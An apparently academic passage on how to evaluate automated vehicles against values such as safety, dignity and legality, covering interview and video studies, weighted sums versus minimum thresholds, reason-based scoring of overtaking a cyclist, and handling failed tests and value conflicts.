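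Safety came up first in every group, especially when finding the car and getting in and out of it. One participant worried that a door that opened automatically would hit him. Another could not find a Tesla's door handle by touch because the handles lie flush with the body. Designers may have thought of both features as conveniences.

Dignity came up when participants discussed what the car should tell its passengers. One participant said of an announcement about a nearby bicycle that "it's almost like it's mocking me". He could not see the bicycle or do anything about it, so the message mainly reminded him of what he had lost. A designer might include such messages on the assumption that a blind passenger wants a full description of the surroundings, and an evaluator who counted announcements would have scored the system as highly accessible.

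Participants didn't want the car to be silent either. One said she would like to ask it "what just happened?" after a sudden stop, and others wanted a say in detours. These remarks could become requirements that the car explain hard braking on request and describe scenery only when asked. Testers can check both, then ask passengers whether the car still feels patronising.

Three researchers independently coded the same 40 minutes of recordings, compared their codes and agreed on 67 initial ones. The first author then coded all the remaining transcripts and the other two coded half each, for 591 coded passages in total. They settled differences by discussion and report no agreement statistic, so a reader can't tell how reliably another team would find dignity in the same passages. Two participants used the word "mocking", so that finding depends less on the coders. However, both were in the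 same focus group, and one may have picked up the word from the other.

The groups also expressed what Ma and colleagues call "faith" in automated cars. One participant explained that blind people trust others with their lives every day, so trusting a machine felt less foreign. This is plausible, but a promotional video may also have raised people's hopes. Before the drive, the researchers played a Waymo video in which the head of a blindness charity explains why she rides with the company. The sample also leaves out anyone who had recently lost their sight, and probably anyone who finds it hard to travel to a university.

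### Watching cars and pedestrians meet

People cannot report what they did not notice, and much of what happens between a car and a pedestrian takes only a second or two, so researchers also use video, which they can replay. In *The Halting problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied recordings of self-driving cars in traffic. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the sample was 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed while trying out the cars. The researchers analysed short sequences in depth rather than counting events across the whole set.

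In one sequence, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. The car slows and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. Somebody in the back seat winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

In the video, the family waved to offer the car the right to go first, but the car didn't take up the offer. By stopping, it seemed to offer to let them go first, and then it withdrew that offer once they had accepted. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, describes road users as using movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A log of this encounter could still look quite good despite this problem, because the car slowed for pedestrians, stopped and hit nobody. Even at a marked crossing,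 it would have passed the legality row of the test plan, provided that the family got out of the way before it reached them.

Engineers still have to turn such an observation into a rule a car can follow. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes this difficulty at Nissan, which hired social scientists to study how cars and pedestrians interact and expected results that could go into algorithms. For the family at the kerb, one candidate rule is that once the car has stopped for somebody, it does not move off while that person is stepping into its path. A team can test this rule in simulation and on a track, but it covers only part of what went wrong.

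The footage can't show how common such encounters are, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload. No one interviewed the family, either. A team at the hidden crossing could instead record every encounter with a fixed camera for several days, briefly interview pedestrians straight afterwards, and collect the car's log for the same minutes.

A pedestrian's own account can explain behaviour that video only shows. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarises the experience of Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars passing him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He would step into the crosswalk and wait to see whether the car would stop. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends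 to cross, including forward motion. If so, a pedestrian who stands still because he is unsure of the car may make it less likely to stop. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. This is one person's experience of one crossing, but evaluators can use it to add pedestrians who hesitate in this way to their simulations.

### Why approval is not enough

Even a careful set of interviews faces an objection. Philosophers of technology distinguish acceptance, which is whether people do in fact go along with something, from acceptability, which is whether it deserves their agreement. The argument runs:

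1. Interviews and ratings show whether people accept a vehicle.
2. A value is realised only if the vehicle's behaviour actually serves it.
3. People can accept a vehicle that does not serve the value, and reject one that does.
4. So acceptance does not show that the value is realised, and rejection does not show that it isn't.

The third step matters most, and it can hold in several ways. People may accept an injustice, especially one that benefits them. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more assertively. One regular passenger had avoided them for trips downtown after once spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, but now had no problem taking them. The same article describes cars bending traffic laws and behaving impatiently towards pedestrians. Her satisfaction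 is good evidence about mobility for passengers, but it cannot justify a burden on other people.

People may also reject something safe because it is new. A pedestrian who has always waited for a driver's nod may refuse to cross in front of a car with no driver, however reliably it stops. But distrust is sometimes justified. One of the Tesla drivers relied on himself even though he thought the software could probably brake faster, and he was right to do so because Tesla told its test users to stay ready to intervene.

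Adaptation is the hardest of these to detect, because people who have adapted may sincerely say they are content. Ma and colleagues describe their participants' faith as a strategy shaped by the need to get around. Someone with few other ways to travel may put up with jerky driving that a sighted person with a car would refuse. Others may stop riding. One participant said after a bad experience or two, he would ask himself whether he really needed to go out that day. If he stayed at home, a survey of passengers would not include him, and average satisfaction might rise.

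### What people's testimony can support

The objection is stronger for some values than for others. Comfort depends largely on how people feel, so an occupant's sincere report of discomfort is direct evidence and can hardly be mistaken, even if the accelerometer shows gentle braking. Dignity depends partly on feelings too, since feeling mocked is part of what was wrong with the announcement about the bicycle. But it also depends on how the car treats people, and a passenger who has grown used to condescension may no longer mention it.

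What people say in interviews is indirect evidence about safety and legality. If a pedestrian says "it was still rolling when I stepped out", the team knows which seconds of the log to examine to measure the stopping margin. For fairness, the reasons people give matter more than how many people give them. If a wheelchair user explains that the car moves off before she can reach the far kerb, the satisfaction of nineteen people who crossed on foot is not a reason to dismiss her objection.

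Adaptation tends to suppress complaints, so a complaint from somebody who depends on the service deserves more weight than the same person's approval. Novelty tends to add complaints, so either effect can explain why people object in the first week and have stopped by the tenth. Investigators can separate the two by asking what people now do differently. If pedestrians still cross at the same place but no longer stare at the car, they have probably become familiar with it. If they now walk to another crossing, they have adapted to something they dislike, even if their ratings have improved.

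### Does a list of values shape what researchers hear?

In *Values as Lived Experience*, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) criticised value sensitive design for giving designers a classification of values. Researchers who begin fieldwork with such a list may recognise the values on it and overlook what local people care about, or fit people's words into a category that changes their meaning. Le Dantec and colleagues also objected to the order of the method's steps, and argued for engaging with people's own expressions of their values from the start.

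The studies of Tesla drivers and blind passengers give the criticism some support. Suryana and colleagues fixed their search words for safety and trust in advance, so their method was unlikely to find any other value. Ma and colleagues drew their codes from the discussions, and heard about mockery. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams spoke to different people about different vehicles. Ma and colleagues also used earlier principles of design for dignity to organise their conclusions, so they approached the transcripts with some ideas already in mind.

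Friedman and colleagues concede much of this in their 2017 survey. They write that a list of values can direct designers to important ones and help justify considering values where doing so is unusual, but that any such list is incomplete and people can misuse it to favour the values it includes. They recommend also using methods that draw values out of stakeholders, and ask researchers to state their own backgrounds and the values the project explicitly supports. They let a project start from a value, a technology, a policy or a context of use, and place few limits on the order of methods.

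This reply only partly resolves the difficulty. The same survey advises interviewers to define beforehand what a topic such as privacy includes, with formal criteria if possible. Without a definition, two coders would struggle to agree, but the definition also limits what they will count as privacy. At the crossing, a team can reduce this risk by having one coder read the first few transcripts without seeing the definitions, and by keeping a code for passages that fit nowhere else. If many passages receive that code, the team should revise its list of values before it interviews anyone else.

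## Reaching a verdict when values or methods disagree

Suppose the team at the hidden crossing has finished its tests. The car kept its stopping margin in every simulated run and on the track, yielded whenever the law required, and got past the lorry promptly. But pedestrians rated it well below human drivers, and a wheelchair user said in an interview that it moves off too soon. The team has to decide whether the controller passes and, if not, what to change.

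Sometimes a change that improves the test results for one value worsens them for another. The methods can also give conflicting results about whether the car serves a given value.

### Three rules for combining values

The test plan for the crossing requires the car to reach a minimum on every value. If it misses any of these minimums it fails overall, so a quick trip can't make up for a near miss. This rule suits values that protect different people. The pedestrian behind the lorry gains nothing from the seconds the occupants save, so those seconds don't compensate her for the risk.

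Minimums have drawbacks too. They can't rank two cars that both pass, they treat a margin of 98 cm the same as one of 10 cm, and sometimes no car passes.

A weighted sum always produces a ranking. Evaluators score each option from 0 to 1 on each value, multiply each score by that value's weight, and add the results. The weights add up to 1. However, a high score on one value can hide a low score on another.

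Evaluators can also keep the scores separate and show every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Economists call the unbeaten options the Pareto front. This method needs no weights, but it usually leaves several options, and some of them may be terrible.

For example, suppose the team has four versions of its controller:

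| Version | Smallest stopping margin | Time to pass the lorry, empty crossing |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1.2 m | 11.0 s |
| X | 2.0 m | 11.8 s |
| Y | 0.4 m | 7.5 s |
| Z | 1.1 m | 11.5 s |

The display omits version Z because W is both safer and faster. It keeps Y, the fastest of the four, although Y fails the 1 m minimum. Applying both rules leaves W and X. The designers can then ask stakeholders whether 80 cm of extra margin is worth 0.8 seconds of delay. A weighted sum would have settled this through the choice of weights, without anyone having to discuss it.

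### How a weighted sum can flip

Suppose option A scores 1.0 on legality and 0.2 on efficiency, while option B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If w is the weight on legality, efficiency gets 1 − w, and the totals are:

A: w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w

B: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

A wins only if w, the weight on legality, is greater than 0.6. B wins by 0.682 to 0.672 when the weight is 0.59, and A wins by 0.688 to 0.678 when it is 0.61. A team that can't explain why legality deserves 0.61 rather than 0.59 can't use the weighted sum to justify its choice.

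The result can also flip when the weights stay the same. Suppose A takes 14 seconds for a trip and B takes 8, and the efficiency score falls evenly from 1 for a 6-second trip to 0 for a 16-second trip. A then scores 0.2 on efficiency and B scores 0.8, and with equal weights B wins overall by 0.7 to 0.6. If the team had put the zero at 26 seconds instead, A would score 0.6 on efficiency and B 0.9, and A would win overall by 0.8 to 0.75.

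A weighted sum may also never select a reasonable compromise. Option C scores 0.8 on legality and 0.45 on efficiency. Neither A nor B beats it on both values, and it is the only one of the three that would pass minimums of 0.7 for legality and 0.4 for efficiency. But no choice of weights makes it win. When the weights make A and B tie at 0.68, C scores 0.66, and changing the weights in either direction puts A or B further ahead.

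If a team does use a weighted sum, it should report the range of weights over which the winner stays the same. If everyone consulted would give legality a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, B wins and their disagreement doesn't affect the result. If their weights run from 0.5 to 0.7, the sum doesn't settle the question, because the winner depends on which weight the team uses.

### Scoring a car against people's reasons

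Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried both a minimum rule and a weighted sum on the paths an automated car might take. They start from the tracking condition of meaningful human control, which says that the car should respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Meaningful human control is also the concept behind the analysis of interviews with Tesla drivers.

The concept of meaningful human control came out of the political debate about autonomous weapons. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, gave it a mathematical form for traffic and demonstrated it on a car overtaking a cyclist. They count society's reasons as well as the driver's, and treat control as a matter of degree. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making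 in Automated Vehicles*, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

Two papers from 2025 apply the tracking condition to a situation from a video of a Tesla. The car is behind a slow cyclist on a road where a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The driver wants to avoid delay, the cyclist doesn't want a car close behind, and a policymaker wants the car to obey the law.

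Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, use a minimum. At every moment, their software gives each person's reasons a score between 0 and 1:

| Person and reason | The score is 1 while | Otherwise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: legality | The car is on its own side | e^(−0.2d), with the car d metres over the line |
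| Driver: efficiency | The car is over 12 m from the cyclist, or has spent under 10 s closer than that | e^(−0.2t), t seconds past the 10 |
| Cyclist: safety | The car is over 8 m away | e^(−0.2d), with the car d metres inside the 8 |
| Cyclist: comfort | The car is over 8 m away, or has spent under 5 s closer than that | e^(−0.2t), t seconds past the 5 |

The software multiplies the cyclist's two scores together. (The paper prints the safety formula with a sign reversed, so that coming closer would raise the score. The second paper prints it the way round shown here.)

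If any person's score drops below 0.7, the software plans a new path. It normally treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle, but when it replans it can reduce the penalty for breaking the traffic rule, which allows paths that cross the line.

In simulation, the car without this check stopped and started behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The driver's score fell almost to zero. With the check, the driver's score triggered a new plan after about 11.5 seconds. The car overtook, returned to its lane and finished in 18 seconds, and all the scores recovered to 1.

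The formulas behind this result are debatable. The policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 m over the line, whereas a police officer might regard any crossing as a violation. The cyclist's safety score falls below the minimum of 0.7 when the car comes within about 6.2 m, which it can't avoid when it overtakes on a two-lane road 7 m wide. Waiting fails the driver's minimum, so neither option meets the minimums for both people.

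A minimum rule can flag this situation but can't choose between the options. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger does not resolve conflicts between values. In the simulated overtaking, relaxing the traffic rule determined the choice. Gerdes's norm permits breaking the law only to avoid a collision, so a driver's impatience would not justify doing so.

### The weighted version

The same team uses a weighted sum in its second paper. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each candidate path by

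S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is one person's score averaged over the whole path, and each w is that person's weight. B is a balance term meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. The full formula also allows each person several reasons with separate weights, but in the experiment each person has only one.

The simulated cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The large-gap overtake scored highest when the cyclist had most of the weight, and staying behind scored highest when the policymaker did. When the top two options had nearly equal scores, a small change in the weights changed the chosen path.

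Some sensitivity is unavoidable when a formula has to pick one of four paths. Near the boundary where the choice changes, the two leading paths have nearly equal scores, so they are about equally good according to the formula. But staying behind a cyclist is very different from crossing a double yellow line, and if people think that difference is important, the near-tie is a reason to doubt the scores.

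The closest pass won when everyone had equal weight, which is also suspicious. Averaging over time may partly explain it, because a close pass is brief. If the cyclist's score were 0.3 for 2 seconds of an 18-second trip and 1 for the rest, the average would be 0.92, even if those 2 seconds were terrifying. Using the lowest score on the trip would expose the problem. Suryana's dissertation notes that designers could replace the simple average with another way of combining scores over time.

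The balance term, B, doesn't protect the cyclist either. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero. (For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper reports 0.487, but its printed formula gives 0.40.) B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path ranks first. If a designer gave the cyclist 1 per cent of the weight, B would lower every score but leave the same path first. Setting a minimum for the cyclist's own score would protect the cyclist.

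### Who sets the weights?

Suryana and colleagues call equal weighting a limitation and leave better methods for later, but they do not say who should set the weights. The 2026 dissertation still lists deriving the weights from data as future work.

Giving each stakeholder equal weight is not neutral, because the result depends on who is on the list. In the choice between options A and B, if the list contains a policymaker who cares about legality and a driver who cares about efficiency, each value gets half the weight and B wins. If the list also includes a local resident who wants cars to obey the law, legality gets two-thirds of the weight and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A team could get the result it wanted by splitting one group of stakeholders in two.

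Researchers could use surveys to set the weights, but people may find it hard to say what share of the total should go to legality. They can probably choose more easily between two filmed manoeuvres, and researchers can then work out which weights fit those choices. But a survey can't settle every disagreement, because drivers outnumber cyclists on many roads, and even if most drivers favoured close passing, that would not make it acceptable to the cyclists.

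The people exposed to a risk should have a say in the minimum protection they receive, and a publicly accountable body should approve it. Weights can then help with the remaining choices, such as trading travel time against comfort. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use the researchers' scores when approving vehicles, without access to a company's source code.

Evaluators can also work backwards from a car's actual choice to the weights that would have produced it. If the scores are right, a car that picks A over B behaves as if legality carried more than 0.6 of the total weight. If the conceptualisation weights the two values equally, the designers have to explain the discrepancy.

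### Have people checked the scores?

Both 2025 papers report only simulation results. The team based its distances and waiting times partly on studies of real cyclists and drivers, but neither paper reports asking cyclists whether the resulting scores match their experience.

The formulas make predictions that cyclists' ratings could refute. With the values in the first paper, a car that follows 7 m behind a cyclist for 20 seconds scores 0.04, and a car that passes 1 m away without following first scores 0.25. So the formula implies that cyclists would prefer the 1 m pass. Researchers could test this by having people ride a bicycle simulator and rate both encounters.

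*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clear majority of automated-vehicle experts recommended overtaking in this scene, despite the ban. That agrees with the low score for staying behind, but it doesn't support the small gap, and the experts' views are a poor substitute for the cyclist's.

*CARE-Drive* tests vision-language models, which take in images and text, rather than the path scores. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 models the overtaking scene with and without a list of 13 human reasons, to see whether the reasons changed the decision. The list moved decisions towards the experts' recommendation, although the models responded to some circumstances more than others. The researchers had chosen the model and prompt partly for how often they reproduced the experts' answer, so agreement on that scene is weak evidence, and how the decision changed with the traffic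 is more informative.

Other work at least compares drivers' behaviour with their experience. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which people shared control with an automated car during overtaking, and combines their reports of how much control they felt they had with measures of their behaviour. Suryana reports from simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular encounters, but can't show whether responsibility can be traced to anyone. These studies are about people in the car, so they don't check the cyclist's and policymaker's scores.

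### When the methods disagree

An apparent disagreement between methods may only mean that one of them had too little data. In Scarì and colleagues' merging experiment, people felt less safe with the automated car, but there were too few collisions to show whether it was more dangerous.

If the data are adequate and the car passes in simulation but pedestrians feel unsafe, the stopping margin may be an incomplete measure of safety. For example, it covers the approach but not how closely the car passes behind somebody who has just crossed. Or the car may be safe but lack what engineers call legibility, meaning that people can't tell from its movement what it will do next. People may also expect an automated car to fail, whatever it does.

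The team can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

1. Search the logs for dangers that the stopping margin leaves out, starting with the crossings that people rated worst.
2. Add a light that comes on when the car begins to brake, explain it to participants, and leave the car's speed unchanged. If ratings rise, legibility is probably part of the problem.
3. Show the original approach again, and tell some participants that a person is driving and others that a computer is. If the ratings differ, expectations are contributing.

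More than one explanation may be true. If expectations explain the low ratings, the team should still take the ratings seriously, because a pedestrian who is afraid of a safe car still loses the use of the crossing. But the remedy may be more experience with the car or information about it, rather than harder braking.

If the car's stopping margins are too small, it has failed on safety, however much people approve of it. Most pedestrians will never meet the car on its worst approach, and those who do may not notice how little room it left.

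The other common patterns call for different tests:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation passes, track fails | Wrong delay, braking rate or sensor model | Feed the commands recorded on the track into the simulator |
| Margins pass, pedestrians feel unsafe | Incomplete measure, poor legibility or low expectations | Check the logs, then vary the signal and what people are told |
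| Pedestrians approve, margins fail | People didn't see the danger, or trust the car too much | Repair the controller and repeat its worst approaches |
| Average ratings are good, one group objects | The average hides a burden on a few people | Recruit more people from that group |
| Crashes are rare, traffic violations are common | Most violations don't end in a crash | Count violations per encounter |
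| Safety passes, mobility fails | A planning fault, needless caution or a real conflict | Run a simpler controller and an oracle in the same scenes |
| The weighted total passes, one value fails | The weights or the averaging hid the failure | Report the worst run for that value separately |

### What to revise

After a failure, the team can revise the controller, the requirement or the conceptualisation. Revising the controller first makes sense if the requirement still seems right and another controller with the same sensors can meet every requirement, which shows that the requirements are compatible. Thornton's February car, for example, mainly needed its path planning repaired rather than its values re-ranked.

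The requirement needs revising when its pass or fail result is wrong about whether the car realises the value. A car might meet every margin and still drive so close behind pedestrians that they run the last few steps. The team would then add a requirement for the distance the car leaves behind pedestrians. A mobility limit can also wrongly fail a car for waiting while somebody crosses slowly.

The conceptualisation needs revising when interviews reveal a person or value that it leaves out, or when no controller can meet all the requirements at once. The second can happen at the crossing. With a 1 m margin, the speed limit derived from the stopping distance falls to zero when the car is 1 m from the crossing. If the lorry still hides part of the crossing from there, and steering further out doesn't improve the view, a car that keeps the margin can never get past.

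Tuning the controller will not solve that problem. The designers have to decide whether the car may creep forward with a smaller margin, and pedestrians should have a say. They could also ask the city to ban parking beside the crossing. The city would then be a stakeholder too, and the first conceptualisation probably didn't include it.

### Changing a threshold after a failure

Suppose the car's smallest margin was 0.8 m and the threshold was 1 m. The team has no new reason to accept 0.8 m just because the car hit nobody, since it knew when it chose the threshold that a car could fall short of 1 m without hitting anyone.

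A better argument for lowering the threshold would not depend on the test result. For example, the team's notes might show that the 1 m threshold included 0.5 m to allow for errors in measuring the car's position. If new equipment reduces the possible error to 0.1 m, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.6 m. The team can check its motives by asking whether it would still have proposed the change if the car had passed with 1.3 m.

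Several other precautions help:

- Somebody outside the controller team approves the change, after hearing from the people the threshold protects.
- The report gives the result against both the old and the new threshold.
- The team tests the car again on scenes it has not used before.
- The report counts every attempt, including those before the change.

The last precaution matters even if the threshold never changes. If an inadequate controller has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

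### Detecting conflicts on the road

Designers will not foresee every conflict between values, so some researchers want the car to look for conflicts while it drives. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) models values as goals and defines a conflict as a situation in which, given the car's beliefs, no available course of action clearly serves its goals better than the others.

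The definition distinguishes real conflicts from those the car identifies. In one example, a car is designed to save time and avoid making cyclists uncomfortable, but it can't detect discomfort, so it overtakes too closely without identifying a conflict. The designers could improve the car's perception, rule out close overtaking, or give travel time less priority.

Rakow and colleagues would also limit which conflicts the car may resolve by itself. They extend the operational design domain (the conditions in which a car is designed to drive) with a ranking of goals and with conditions for entering and leaving. In their motorway example, the car may trade emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow against one another. The driver accepts up to 20 per cent extra travel time. If the car is 85 per cent confident that the trip will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do.

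Asking somebody is harder at the hidden crossing, because a car 14 m away travelling at 10 m/s arrives in 1.4 seconds. That leaves almost no time to explain the conflict and wait for an answer. The proposal therefore has the car estimate the last moment when an answer would be useful and prepare a fallback manoeuvre. At the crossing, the fallback would have to be slowing down early, so the designers would still need to settle the main conflict in advance.

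The car also can't recognise a conflict that involves a value missing from its goals. Rakow and colleagues would therefore let people report bad encounters and have developers compare the reports with the car's logs. If a cyclist felt intimidated because the car splashed them, developers could not explain the complaint from a log of speeds and distances. They could then start recording whether the road was wet.

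To test such a detector, a team would need scenes with a known conflict and similar scenes without one. False alarms matter a great deal if conflicts are rare. If one approach in a hundred involves a real conflict, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these but also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary approaches, about five in six alarms would be false. These rates are hypothetical, because Rakow and colleagues report no implementation or test of their design.
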